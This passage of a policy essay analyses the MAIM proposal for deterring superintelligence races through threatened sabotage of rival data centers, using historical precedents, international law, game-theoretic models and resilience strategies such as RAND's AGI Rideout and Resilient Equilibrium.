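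China's leaders might take AI very seriously and still prefer not to attack. Mueller's chapter describes a "fast follower" strategy, in which China lets the Americans get to AGI first, steals or copies what it can, and counts on putting the technology to better use. Under that strategy, sabotage would slow the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private American lab.

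China may not distinguish between American AI companies and the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which found that they consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

Another contributor to the same volume, the political scientist James Fearon, argues that AGI would not end nuclear deterrence. No one could test a disarming first strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably, or keep its weapons off any network. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs smuggled into ports. Fearon concludes that states have less reason to adopt extreme policies out of fear that a rival will get AGI first. If leaders in Beijing agree with him, they have little reason to risk a war over a data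 center.

Patell and Guest list three things an adversary might doubt: that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use that advantage to destroy the adversary. A government that gave each of these an even chance, given the ones before it, would put the overall danger at one in eight. Some governments would go to war over a one-in-eight chance of national destruction, but many would look for something less drastic first.

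### When the United States decided not to bomb China's nuclear program

Hendrycks and colleagues cite American planning against China's nuclear program in the early 1960s as a precedent, but its outcome is less helpful to their case.

Documents described by the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute in Washington, show that President Kennedy and his top advisers considered bombing raids and covert paramilitary operations against China's nuclear weapons program. Kennedy's aides and CIA officials discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials. In January 1963 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese bomb were the two issues most on the president's mind. That July, Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the program. Historians disagree about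 whether Kennedy meant military action, and Khrushchev showed no interest. The administration also began a huge intelligence effort, according to Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, the most detailed account of the episode.

State Department officials concluded in an October 1963 study that a Chinese bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory, according to a later National Security Archive collection. They expected it to change little else. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes their view that even intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries. They expected China to keep probing its neighbors and supporting revolutions, which they thought existing American policy could deal with. Secretary of State Dean Rusk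 received the study favorably.

In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than attack without provocation. They would reconsider if fighting with China broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb a month later.

An American attack on China's nuclear program in 1964 would have been much safer than an attack by either country on the other's data centers today, because China had no nuclear weapons and the United States had thousands. Johnson's advisers still decided against it, which is strong evidence that governments hesitate to start preventive wars even when they are much stronger.

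In 1964, American officials decided against attacking China's nuclear program largely because they thought the United States could live with a Chinese bomb. MAIM assumes that no great power could live with a rival's superintelligence, and a government that believed this would find their reasoning unpersuasive. The officials also left open an attack if war with China began for other reasons. Delaney makes the same point about Taiwan, arguing that an attack on American data centers would seem much less outlandish once the two countries were already fighting.

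The Soviet Union made a similar threat in 1969, during its border conflict with China. Soviet officials hinted at strikes on Chinese nuclear sites and asked American diplomats how the United States would react. China soon agreed to talks about the border, which many historians attribute partly to the threat, but it kept its small nuclear arsenal.

### What international law allows

The United Nations Charter prohibits the threat of force as well as its use. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Publicly threatening to bomb a rival's data centers could therefore be illegal even if no attack followed.

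The UN Charter's ban on force has two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution. States can also defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments accept that this covers an attack about to happen. Their usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. It requires that the need to act be immediate and leave no time for deliberation. According to Mueller's chapter, a pre-emptive war may be legal, but a merely preventive one usually isn't.

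Most attacks under MAIM would be preventive. In a comparable case in June 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration argued for a looser standard of imminence because some weapons can be used without warning. A government could extend that argument to AI by claiming that the start of a recursion was its last chance to act, but few states have accepted such a broad right of self-defense.

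The law is more permissive about the milder steps on MAIM's escalation ladder, and it mostly doesn't prohibit espionage. A cyberattack counts as force if its effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. Degrading a training run probably wouldn't meet that test, though some governments would still call it a violation of sovereignty. States may also respond to a breach of their rights with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be illegal. Training a powerful AI doesn't currently breach any obligation to other countries. If states signed a treaty limiting such training, exceeding the limit would be a breach, and the other parties could justify non-violent sabotage much more easily.

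In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and a rival that threatens sabotage is trying to preserve some balance of power.

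If the project really is a bid for total dominance, the self-defense argument is morally reasonable, though it stretches the legal meaning of self-defense a long way. But the threatening state decides for itself whether the project is such a bid, based on intelligence that could easily be wrong. The project might belong to a company trying to sell software. "Unilateral" therefore seems a fair description even if the saboteur's motive is defensive.

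International law would not necessarily stop an attack. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, although many international lawyers considered the strikes illegal. The law probably matters more afterwards, when the attacker wants its allies' support and its trading partners are considering sanctions.

### Why a racing state might carry on

Rehman and colleagues argue that a racing state might not stop even if it completely believes the threat, because stopping would be about as bad for it as being sabotaged. Both would end its AI program, but stopping would end it for certain, whereas the sabotage might fail.

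Mazarr adds that a state could prevent an attack by reaching superintelligence before its rival strikes. The threat might therefore encourage the state to hurry.

A state could lose more by defying MAIM's threat than by obeying it. To comply, it would have to give up an intelligence recursion, but it could keep its chatbots, coding tools and military AI. Physical attacks on its data centers would damage those as well. The objection that a state loses as much by complying as by being sabotaged is strongest when the sabotage would hit only the forbidden project. The threatening state would also find that kind of sabotage easiest to justify.

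American threats have made other states comply only 18% to 31% of the time, depending on which political scientists' count is used. These figures cover demands to change course, which usually fail more often than warnings not to start something. MAIM would be a warning to a state that had not begun a recursion, but it would increasingly become a demand as AI took over more of that state's research.

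Politics could also keep a government from backing down when it should. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American president who slowed AI development because of a Chinese threat would be accused of weakness and of giving in to blackmail. Delaney observes that the president could avoid some of this by attributing the slowdown to America's own safety concerns. He also warns that Washington might not take the threat seriously, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. The MIRI essay raises a problem specific to AI, which is that private companies are doing the work. A government can therefore keep racing by leaving them alone, and may be afraid to interfere in case the country loses its lead.

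### How much punishment the threat would need

A simple inequality shows when racing would pay. Let V be the value to the racing state of finishing the project rather than having none, s the chance that sabotage ends the project, and P any further punishment that comes with the sabotage. Racing pays when

(1 − s)V > sP.

The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is the expected punishment. If P is zero, racing is worthwhile whenever sabotage has any chance of failing. This is Rehman and colleagues' objection in mathematical form. The inequality omits the project's cost, which would be small compared with the prize MAIM describes.

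Suppose the finished project is worth V = 100. If sabotage has an 80% chance of ending the project, the expected gain from racing is 20, and the punishment has to exceed 25 to deter it. If sabotage has a 50% chance, the punishment has to exceed 100, which is more than the finished project is worth. Unreliable sabotage therefore needs to be backed by a threat of heavy punishment.

The value of s depends on the rival's willingness to attack as well as its ability. If the racing state thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will attack and an 80% chance that an attack would work, s is 0.48 and the necessary punishment rises to about 108. A government that has spent heavily on cyberweapons can still fail to deter a rival that doubts it would use them.

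Sabotage may also delay a project without ending it. If a delayed project is still worth 60 and s is 0.8, the punishment has to exceed 85, because every point of value that survives the attack adds a point to the punishment needed.

V depends partly on what the other side does. If the United States stops and China continues, the United States loses the prize and may also be dominated. If both stop, it loses much less. If an offer of mutual restraint reduces V from 100 to 40, the punishment needed at an s of 0.8 falls from 25 to 10. A state that threatens sabotage therefore has a good reason to accept the same limit itself.

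A rival might believe the threat of sabotage but doubt the threat of heavier punishment, a drawback the inequality doesn't show. Once sabotage has stopped a project, punishing the racing state further gains the attacker little and invites retaliation. MIRI also notes that strategists generally consider denial more stable than punishment, so making up for weak sabotage with heavier punishment makes the whole arrangement more dangerous.

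Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the equal-cost objection that threats can still slow a project, raise its costs and steer it toward safer methods, even if the state keeps racing. Steering it toward safer methods is probably the most useful of these effects, and the same arithmetic supports it. Suppose a recursion would be worth 100 but has a 50% chance of being lost to sabotage, while a slower program under close human supervision would be worth 60 and rivals would leave it alone. The recursion has an expected value of 50, so the state should choose the slower program even without any threat of punishment.

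The threat has to achieve much less to steer AI development in this way than to stop it. But the rival must be able to tell the two programs apart from outside, which is difficult for the reasons already given. It must also tolerate the slower program, even though that program might eventually lead to superintelligence too.

### A promise not to attack a state that complies

A threat works only if its target can avoid the harm by complying. In a passage cited by the think tank Defense Priorities, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that someone who announces he will shoot regardless gives his victim no choice. "One more step and I shoot" has to include a promise not to shoot if the other person stops.

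The inequality can take account of this. Let q be the chance that a state which complies will suffer the punishment anyway. Racing then exposes it to only s − q of extra risk, so deterrence needs

P > (1 − s)V / (s − q).

The table shows the minimum punishment when V is 100.

| Chance that sabotage ends the project | Complying state is safe | 20% chance of punishment anyway | 40% chance of punishment anyway |
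|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 14 | 20 |
| 80% | 25 | 33 | 50 |
| 50% | 100 | 167 | 500 |

If a state that complies is as likely to be punished as one that races, no punishment is large enough to make it comply. A larger punishment only frightens the state more, because complying doesn't reduce its risk.

States would have several reasons to doubt the promise. The threatening state could attack by mistake, because many of its alarms might be false. It might also find that sabotage helped its own companies, and continue after its rival had obeyed. Inspections would show it where the important sites were. And a promise from China wouldn't bind Russia, which Delaney thinks may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it has less hope of catching up.

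Past cases give governments reason to be cautious about complying with such threats. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein concluded that sanctions would continue whether or not he admitted inspectors, and he stopped cooperating. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear program in 2003, and eight years later American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by the political scientists Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, argues that as a state grows more powerful, its threats become more credible and its promises of restraint less so. A reputation for restraint makes those promises easier to believe, but a country that has recently sabotaged its rival's data centers won't have one.

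MAIM also starts from the claim that states can't trust a rival's promises about how it would use superintelligence. Patell and Guest argue that the balance of power may shift so far that the penalties for breaking such promises become trivial, and that leaders' intentions may change once they can do as they like. MAIM still relies on a promise that a state which gives up its recursion will be left in peace. That promise is easier to believe because it has to hold only while the two sides remain roughly equal and the complying state can still hit back.

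Patell and Guest focus mainly on the harder promise, that the United States would never use AI to threaten China's survival. If China believed it, China would have less reason to attack. A public pledge might not be enough, because American voters may not punish a president who gains by breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries can punish the United States only if they still have some power over it. A stronger option is to make the promise difficult or impossible to break, for instance by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. Delaney suggests that such a model would also have to block attempts to build a successor without the safeguard. China would need some way to check that these protections were in place and worked.

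Patell and Guest admit that fully reassuring China is very difficult if the United States is certain to get a decisive advantage. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which China is unsure about both the technology and American intentions. A modest increase in trust might then be enough to keep China from starting a war, especially if it expected to catch up later.

Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. He concedes that there is too little trust for such promises to work on their own. If they did work, they would remove the threat of sabotage, which MAIM relies on to enforce a limit.

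### Threats against the saboteur

The racing state can also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its data centers, and hides how far its AI has progressed. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

One policy proposal contains a milder version of this threat. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists from industry, government and civil society and asked 14 workshop participants to rate possible improvements to AI security. The participants rated a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI among the ten most important. The strategy would combine a detailed, mostly secret policy to guide the government with a short public statement that leaves the exact response vague.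 Possible responses include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

Gekker and colleagues argue that foreign governments may currently see little risk in attacking American AI, because private companies own most of it and Washington has never said how it would respond. No government office is responsible for deciding this. They also see a danger in announcing a policy on how it would respond, since declaring AI a strategic asset signals to adversaries that it is worth attacking.

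Sanctions might discourage theft or minor sabotage, but they probably wouldn't deter a government that feared for its survival. Suppose China expects to lose 100 if the United States finishes its project, and an attack has an even chance of preventing that. The attack is then worth 50 to China, so losing 10 to sanctions wouldn't deter it. A 10% risk of a nuclear war in which China would lose 1,000 probably would deter it, but carrying out that threat would be a disaster for the United States too.

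Threatening to sabotage China's AI in return has a different weakness, which is that a government losing the race may be glad to see both sides' projects destroyed. Mueller's chapter compares this to a chess exchange in which the player who is behind gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

Mueller describes ways to make retaliation more believable, such as making public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon, or putting likely targets near civilian populations so that an attack seems more likely to escalate. MAIM's proponents instead want data centers far from cities.

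A country can undermine a rival's attempt to limit its AI through sabotage by threatening to retaliate. If Washington persuades Beijing that it would retaliate massively for an attack on American data centers, Beijing can no longer use the threat of such an attack to limit American AI. Washington likewise loses this means of restraining China if Beijing makes its own threat of retaliation credible.

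## How sabotage could escalate, and whether states should stay vulnerable

A saboteur wants to stop a rival's AI project without causing anything else to happen. Whether the attack escalates depends largely on the victim, who has to work out what it was for and how to respond, probably in a hurry and with poor information.

### From sabotage to war

Suppose American engineers find foreign malware in a large data center while Chinese warships are exercising near Taiwan. The intruders might want to spoil a training run, steal a model, or shut down computers that the US military would need in a war. The same access can often serve all three purposes. Investigators may need months to tell which one the intruders had in mind, but a president in a crisis might have only days to decide how to respond.

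Undetected sabotage can be dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had weakened it. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

Governments can misread ordinary events as well as attacks. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report that spring. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The title may be too strong, since stopping one ship would not necessarily have led to war. But a similar mistake about an AI project could be harder to catch, because the purpose of a training run is much harder to check than a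 ship's cargo.

An attack can also do more damage than the attacker intended. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It spread around the world within hours and crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, among many others. No country went to war over it, perhaps because most of the victims outside Ukraine were clearly hit by accident.

Accidental damage would be harder to excuse if it affected the armed forces. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which are also the companies a saboteur would most want to slow down. If an attack on one of their data centers cut off service to a military customer, American commanders might take it for the start of a war.

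Retaliation can cause escalation even when both sides understand each other perfectly. A victim that does nothing may invite more attacks, so it hits back a little harder, and the saboteur then faces the same choice. The record of cyber sabotage is fairly reassuring. After Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges, Iran is thought to have carried out cyberattacks on American banks and on the oil company Saudi Aramco, where a malicious program wiped some 30,000 computers, but it didn't fire missiles. However, Iran was much weaker than the United States, and it could replace the centrifuges. A nuclear-armed government that thought it was losing the AI race for good would have less reason to keep its response small.

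Time pressure makes each of these dangers worse. A government may believe that its rival's AI will soon be able to defend itself, so an attack that would work today might fail in three months. Rendall and colleagues add that some analysts expect advanced AI to find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers. Even if those analysts are wrong, a government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent this way might be quick to attack in a crisis. Such a crisis is more likely because Taiwan is already in dispute and produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

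MAIM's proponents consider physical attacks on data centers "likely unnecessary", though their escalation ladder goes up to broader hostilities. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which discusses the proposal, praised it for openly including conventional missile attacks.

### A hair-trigger balance

Rehman and colleagues think MAIM would make such a war more likely. Neither side could tell when the other's AI had reached the critical point, so each would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". They warn that this could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

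Fear of falling behind could also make states quick to attack. If two equal rivals both lose their data centers, they remain roughly equal, but if only one does, the other may reach superintelligence while the first rebuilds. A state that expects sabotage therefore has a motive to sabotage first, and its rival knows this. Because many alarms are also likely to be false, two governments that would both prefer to leave each other alone could still end up attacking.

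Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. Some opponents of racing agree about the cause. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among five catastrophic risks from AI that a race would increase. They argue that a country has an incentive to go to war first if it expects AGI to let its rival dominate it, especially if the rival can't credibly promise restraint.

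The reply is right that states would have a motive for sabotage even without MAIM. But MAIM would also give them more opportunity, because states would keep their projects within a rival's reach. Its inspections and agreed escalation ladders would reduce the risk by making misunderstandings rarer. A government could easily adopt the threats without the inspections, since threats need nobody else's consent, but this would bring most of the danger with little of the benefit.

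### When a state might attack first

The most systematic study of this question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). It sets out the judgments that push leaders toward preventive attack, applies them to AGI, and works through three scenarios. RAND later published it as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

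Their framework has four variables. The last column of the table is an estimate of what following MAIM's advice would do to each.

| What leaders have to judge | What makes an attack more likely | Probable effect of MAIM's advice |
|---|---|---|
| How power is about to shift | A large, fast and lasting shift toward a hostile rival | Little direct effect, though warnings about superintelligence may strengthen the belief |
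| Whether an attack would work | Exposed and concentrated targets | More likely, because projects stay exposed |
| What an attack would cost | Little risk of a wider war | More likely, because remote sites and agreed ladders make an attack less costly |
| Whether conflict is inevitable anyway | An expectation of war, or of extortion once the rival is stronger | Unclear |

The second and third rows describe a trade-off for MAIM, because the features that make a threat believable and keep a limited attack from escalating also make the attack more tempting.

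According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that the first country's lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to attack.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in *Import AI 430* (2025) that telling officials how powerful AI may become could itself make war more likely. The problem is especially acute for MAIM, because its threats depend on leaders taking superintelligence seriously.

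Burdette and Demelash judge that, overall, the probability of war is low in absolute terms. To gamble on war, a state's leaders would have to believe that the shift in power was irreversible and would leave them at the mercy of enemies determined to destroy them. They would also have to believe that force could prevent the shift without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. Few governments are likely to hold all these beliefs at once.

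They also find that a preventive attack is relatively more likely when the aim is to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is to prevent one. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM's standard case, in which the lagging country attacks the leader. A state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked and might trust it to weaken any retaliation, so it could be more confident about attacking than a rival acting on a forecast. If so, the main danger might come after a state has AGI, by which point MAIM was supposed to have stopped the race.

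Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and technology companies in an AI race. The game's developers found that governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes resorted to military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Players don't suffer the consequences of a real war, so this is weak evidence about how often real governments would attack, but it does suggest that people who are losing readily think of attacking.

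### What the formal models assume

Several researchers have used game theory to ask whether two rational states could avoid racing or sabotage. Their answers differ mostly because they assume different things about what happens to a state that waits.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Economic growth would be highest if both cooperated, but both choose sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give payoffs for racing that have the same structure. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both race and get 2.

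Root then adds AGI "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry less stable. The repeated-play result is surprising because repetition usually helps cooperation. With the payoffs above, a state that breaks an agreement gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round if its rival never cooperates again. Cooperation can therefore last if each side values the next round at least half as much as the current one.

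An AGI race might not have a next round. If each round has a 60% chance of producing a breakthrough that decides the race, the next round counts for at most 40% as much as this one, and the agreement breaks down. Root's version may not work exactly this way, but the example shows why past success in bargaining would offer limited reassurance near the end of a race.

In the last version, Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and loss of control. These risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on limiting the spread of dangerous AI.

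Shared danger has no such effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan. His threshold for a nuclear first strike, given earlier, is (I + (1 − π)D) / π. It rises with D, the damage from retaliation, so fear of disaster restrains both sides.

In the AGI race, I is instead the cost of deployment, π the chance that whoever deploys AGI keeps it under control, and D the disaster that hits both countries if they don't. If the winner gets the whole prize V, the two possible payoffs are

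deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term, D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state deploys if V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

With a deployment cost of 1, an even chance of control, and a disaster of 100, the nuclear formula gives a threshold of 102, but the AGI threshold is only 2. If the disaster is ten times worse, the nuclear threshold rises to 1,002 and the AGI threshold stays at 2.

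Now suppose the disaster is 100 and the prize is worth 50. Deploying has an expected value of −26, but waiting for the rival to deploy has an expected value of −50, so each state rationally deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens, here between 2 and 102, the "suicide region". The range grows as the disaster gets worse, because deployment needs a larger prize to be worthwhile in its own right, while the prize at which states deploy doesn't change.

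The result depends on assuming that if the first state waits, the rival will deploy with the same chance of disaster. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, waiting would be worth zero, and D would restrain states as it does in the nuclear case. A model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for RAND covers states that have not yet started racing and can still choose to cooperate. According to Tan, mutual restraint becomes stable in that model once the cost of losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

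Sabotage might seem to rescue Tan's racers, since a state that waits could then stop its rival. Suppose each side can stop the other's deployment with probability s, at no cost to itself. The threshold becomes

I / ((1 − s)π).

With the same numbers and a 60% chance of stopping a deployment, this raises the threshold from 2 to 5. D still does not appear in the formula, because the remaining chance of disaster is the same whichever state goes first. For a prize of 100, sabotage would have to work 98% of the time to make racing not worthwhile. Sabotage would make a disaster less likely, since most deployments would fail, but it would not make either state more cautious about trying.

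Distrust makes matters worse. In another version of the model, each state thinks it is better than its rival at controlling AI. If a state gives itself a 60% chance of keeping control and its rival only 50%, reaching AGI first is worth an extra 10 to it in avoided disaster. With a deployment cost of 1, the state would deploy even if AGI had no other value. The same belief, which a government could hold in good faith, would also be a strong motive for sabotage.

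Better monitoring helps only early in a race. Tan argues that a leader that can see its rival is far behind has time for safety work. But a state that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Under MAIM, it could attack instead. Inspections that prevent mistaken attacks early on could therefore give a state clear grounds for a deliberate attack near the end.

All of these models leave out a great deal. Tan's players are identical and care only about expected value, while people in real governments disagree, dislike risk and sometimes do nothing. The models are most useful for identifying what would have to change, which in Tan's case is the belief that the rival will go ahead regardless.

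### Leaving data centers exposed

MAIM asks governments to leave their AI projects open to attack and to build data centers far from cities.

The best precedent for agreeing to stay vulnerable is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to defend no more than two areas against missiles, and two years later they reduced the limit to one. Most of their cities remained exposed, so neither government could expect to start a nuclear war and block the other's retaliation. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

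But the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty protected the ability to retaliate. Both superpowers left cities exposed while they buried missiles in silos and hid them in submarines. MAIM would expose the AI projects themselves, which are more like the missiles than the cities. The superpowers also gave up very little, because missile defenses then worked badly. The United States completed its one permitted missile defense site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months. A government that left its data centers open to attack might give up defenses that work.

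Compliance would also be harder to check than it was with limits on missile defense, which needed large radars that satellites could spot. Satellites can show whether a data center is underground, but not whether its software is secure. The surest way to confirm that a rival has kept its networks vulnerable is to break into them.

The case for moving data centers away from cities is stronger. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people, so the victim would have less reason to escalate. But the attacker would also have less to lose by attacking, which is one of the conditions that Burdette and Demelash associate with preventive war. The industry has already built much of its capacity in or near cities. The world's largest cluster of data centers is in the suburbs of Washington, and Colossus 2 is in Memphis.

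One argument holds that improving cybersecurity alone could make a crisis more violent. If a state makes its AI projects nearly impossible to hack but leaves the buildings exposed, a rival that wants to stop them may have only missiles left. Milder sabotage would no longer work, so the rival's first effective step would be an act of war.

The rival might also do nothing. Governments have good reasons to avoid bombing a nuclear power, so in most cases excellent cybersecurity would probably end the threat of sabotage. The argument is strongest when the rival is desperate, which is also when the consequences would be worst.

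### The danger of protecting them too late

Protecting data centers could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance its rival will make a bid for dominance next year. It would lose 100 if the bid succeeded. Attacking would add a loss of 20 from retaliation and other damage, whether or not the attack worked. The government can attack now, wait and attack only if the bid turns out to be real, or never attack. Suppose also that it would find out in time whether the bid was real. The table shows its expected loss from each choice, using these invented numbers.

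| Chance that an attack works | Attack now | Wait, and attack only if the bid is real | Never attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% now and next year | 32 | **20** | 40 |
| 70% now, 30% next year | **32** | 36 | 40 |
| 30% now and next year | 48 | **36** | 40 |
| 10% now and next year | 56 | 44 | **40** |

While the rival's sites stay exposed, the government's best choice is to wait. If it sees the rival starting to bury or disperse them, so that an attack next year would probably fail, its best choice is to attack now, even though there is a 60% chance that the rival wasn't planning anything. Attacking is never worthwhile once the sites are so well protected that it has only a 10% chance of working.

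This supports the critics' preferred outcome but is also a reason not to reach it late. A country that wants hardened data centers should build them before its rivals believe that a decisive moment is near. After that, construction could look like preparation for a rush to build superintelligence. The United States and China might face this problem. The Emirati officials who are considering mountain sites after Iran's strikes probably don't, since nobody expects the UAE to dominate the world.

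The top and bottom rows also show what the two camps disagree about. With exposed sites, the government expects to lose 20 and has a 40% chance of attacking. With well-protected sites, it expects to lose 40 but never attacks. MAIM's proponents would say that fear of an attack makes the bid less likely, which would further reduce the expected loss with exposed sites. Critics would answer that the loss from attacking a nuclear power is much greater than 20. If that loss were 80, the government would do better not to attack even when the sites were exposed.

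### Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium

Most of the arguments for protecting AI projects from sabotage come from researchers at RAND. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they worked at different institutions.

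Frelinger and Mueller call their proposal AGI Rideout. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards, so that a government doesn't have to launch its missiles on the first warning. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, and to keep as many options as possible open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

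Rideout reduces the pressure to act immediately, because a country that can survive a surprise has time to find out what happened. But the plan assumes that a country can survive the surprise. If superintelligence could overwhelm every defense within weeks, a country could protect its own data centers perfectly and still lose. The plan is much more convincing if AI advances gradually enough for defenders to adapt.

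Mazarr makes that gradualism the basis of his alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He thinks the main danger is a growing series of separate threats, such as terrorists making a pathogen or an AI system causing harm on its own. Bombing another country's data centers would do little about most of these. His strategy has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others.
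- **Intelligence.** Each country learns as much as it can about AI progress elsewhere, and about accidents and misuse.
- **Continued investment.** The United States keeps up in AI, so that fear of falling behind doesn't drive it to something desperate.
- **Resilience.** The country protects its AI industry, infrastructure and population well enough that no attacker could expect to get away with a first strike.

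Some of these parts conflict. Mazarr's methods of protection include hiding parts of the AI industry, which would make it harder for a rival to confirm that nothing alarming was happening. Heavy investment behind strong defenses could also look to Beijing like the bid for dominance that MAIM describes. He relies on assurances and good intelligence to prevent this.

A promise not to attack particular sites has a precedent. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those sites every January, through several military crises. Each side writes its own list, so the agreement doesn't cover secret facilities, and fear of retaliation may explain the restraint better than the agreement does. Still, the example shows that hostile nuclear powers can maintain such an agreement for decades without much trust.

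Neither RAND strategy would enforce a limit on AI development. A state that made itself safe from sabotage could build whatever it liked, including a system it couldn't control. Mazarr's program includes work on AI alignment and control, but leaves that work to each country. Having no enforced limit is acceptable if the main fear is a war between great powers, but if the main fear is that somebody will lose control of a superintelligence, protecting data centers could make things worse.

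### How the United States could reassure a rival

The United States could also make an attack less likely by reassuring its rivals, which Patell and Guest argue would be in its own interest. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war.

Any state can claim to be restrained, so they look for signals that would burden an aggressive state more than a restrained one. The table lists the four kinds of costly signal they consider.

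| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Does keeping its word reduce the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, to nothing | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Mobilizing troops |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers some or all of it | Assets held in escrow |

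Sunk and installment costs are poor signals of restraint. A state that secretly planned to dominate the world would gain even more from avoiding an attack than a peaceful state would, so it would willingly bear the same costs. Rivals can distinguish the two only if the cost depends on the state's later behavior.

The remaining options are pledges and escrow. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand over something valuable and lose it if it broke its promise. The deposit would have to be worth more to an aggressive government than what it could gain by dominating its rivals. AI-driven growth could also make the deposit less important, because a sum equal to 10% of the American economy would be only 1% of an economy ten times larger.

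Sharing the benefits of AI faces a similar problem of scale. Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser of the race a share of the winner's gains, which would weaken the motive to win. In his model, with a deployment cost of 1, an even chance of control and a disaster of 100, closing the suicide region would require a share of about 49.5%. Congress seems very unlikely to promise China almost half the proceeds of American AI. A smaller share would still help a little, and might be worth offering for other reasons.

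Patell and Guest admit that the technology for building restraint into AI systems isn't ready. Developers can't yet make a model refuse reliably. Special hardware could help enforce limits on what a system can do, but it might take several years to develop. Even a system with these restraints could speed up ordinary research, and someone could turn the results into weapons.

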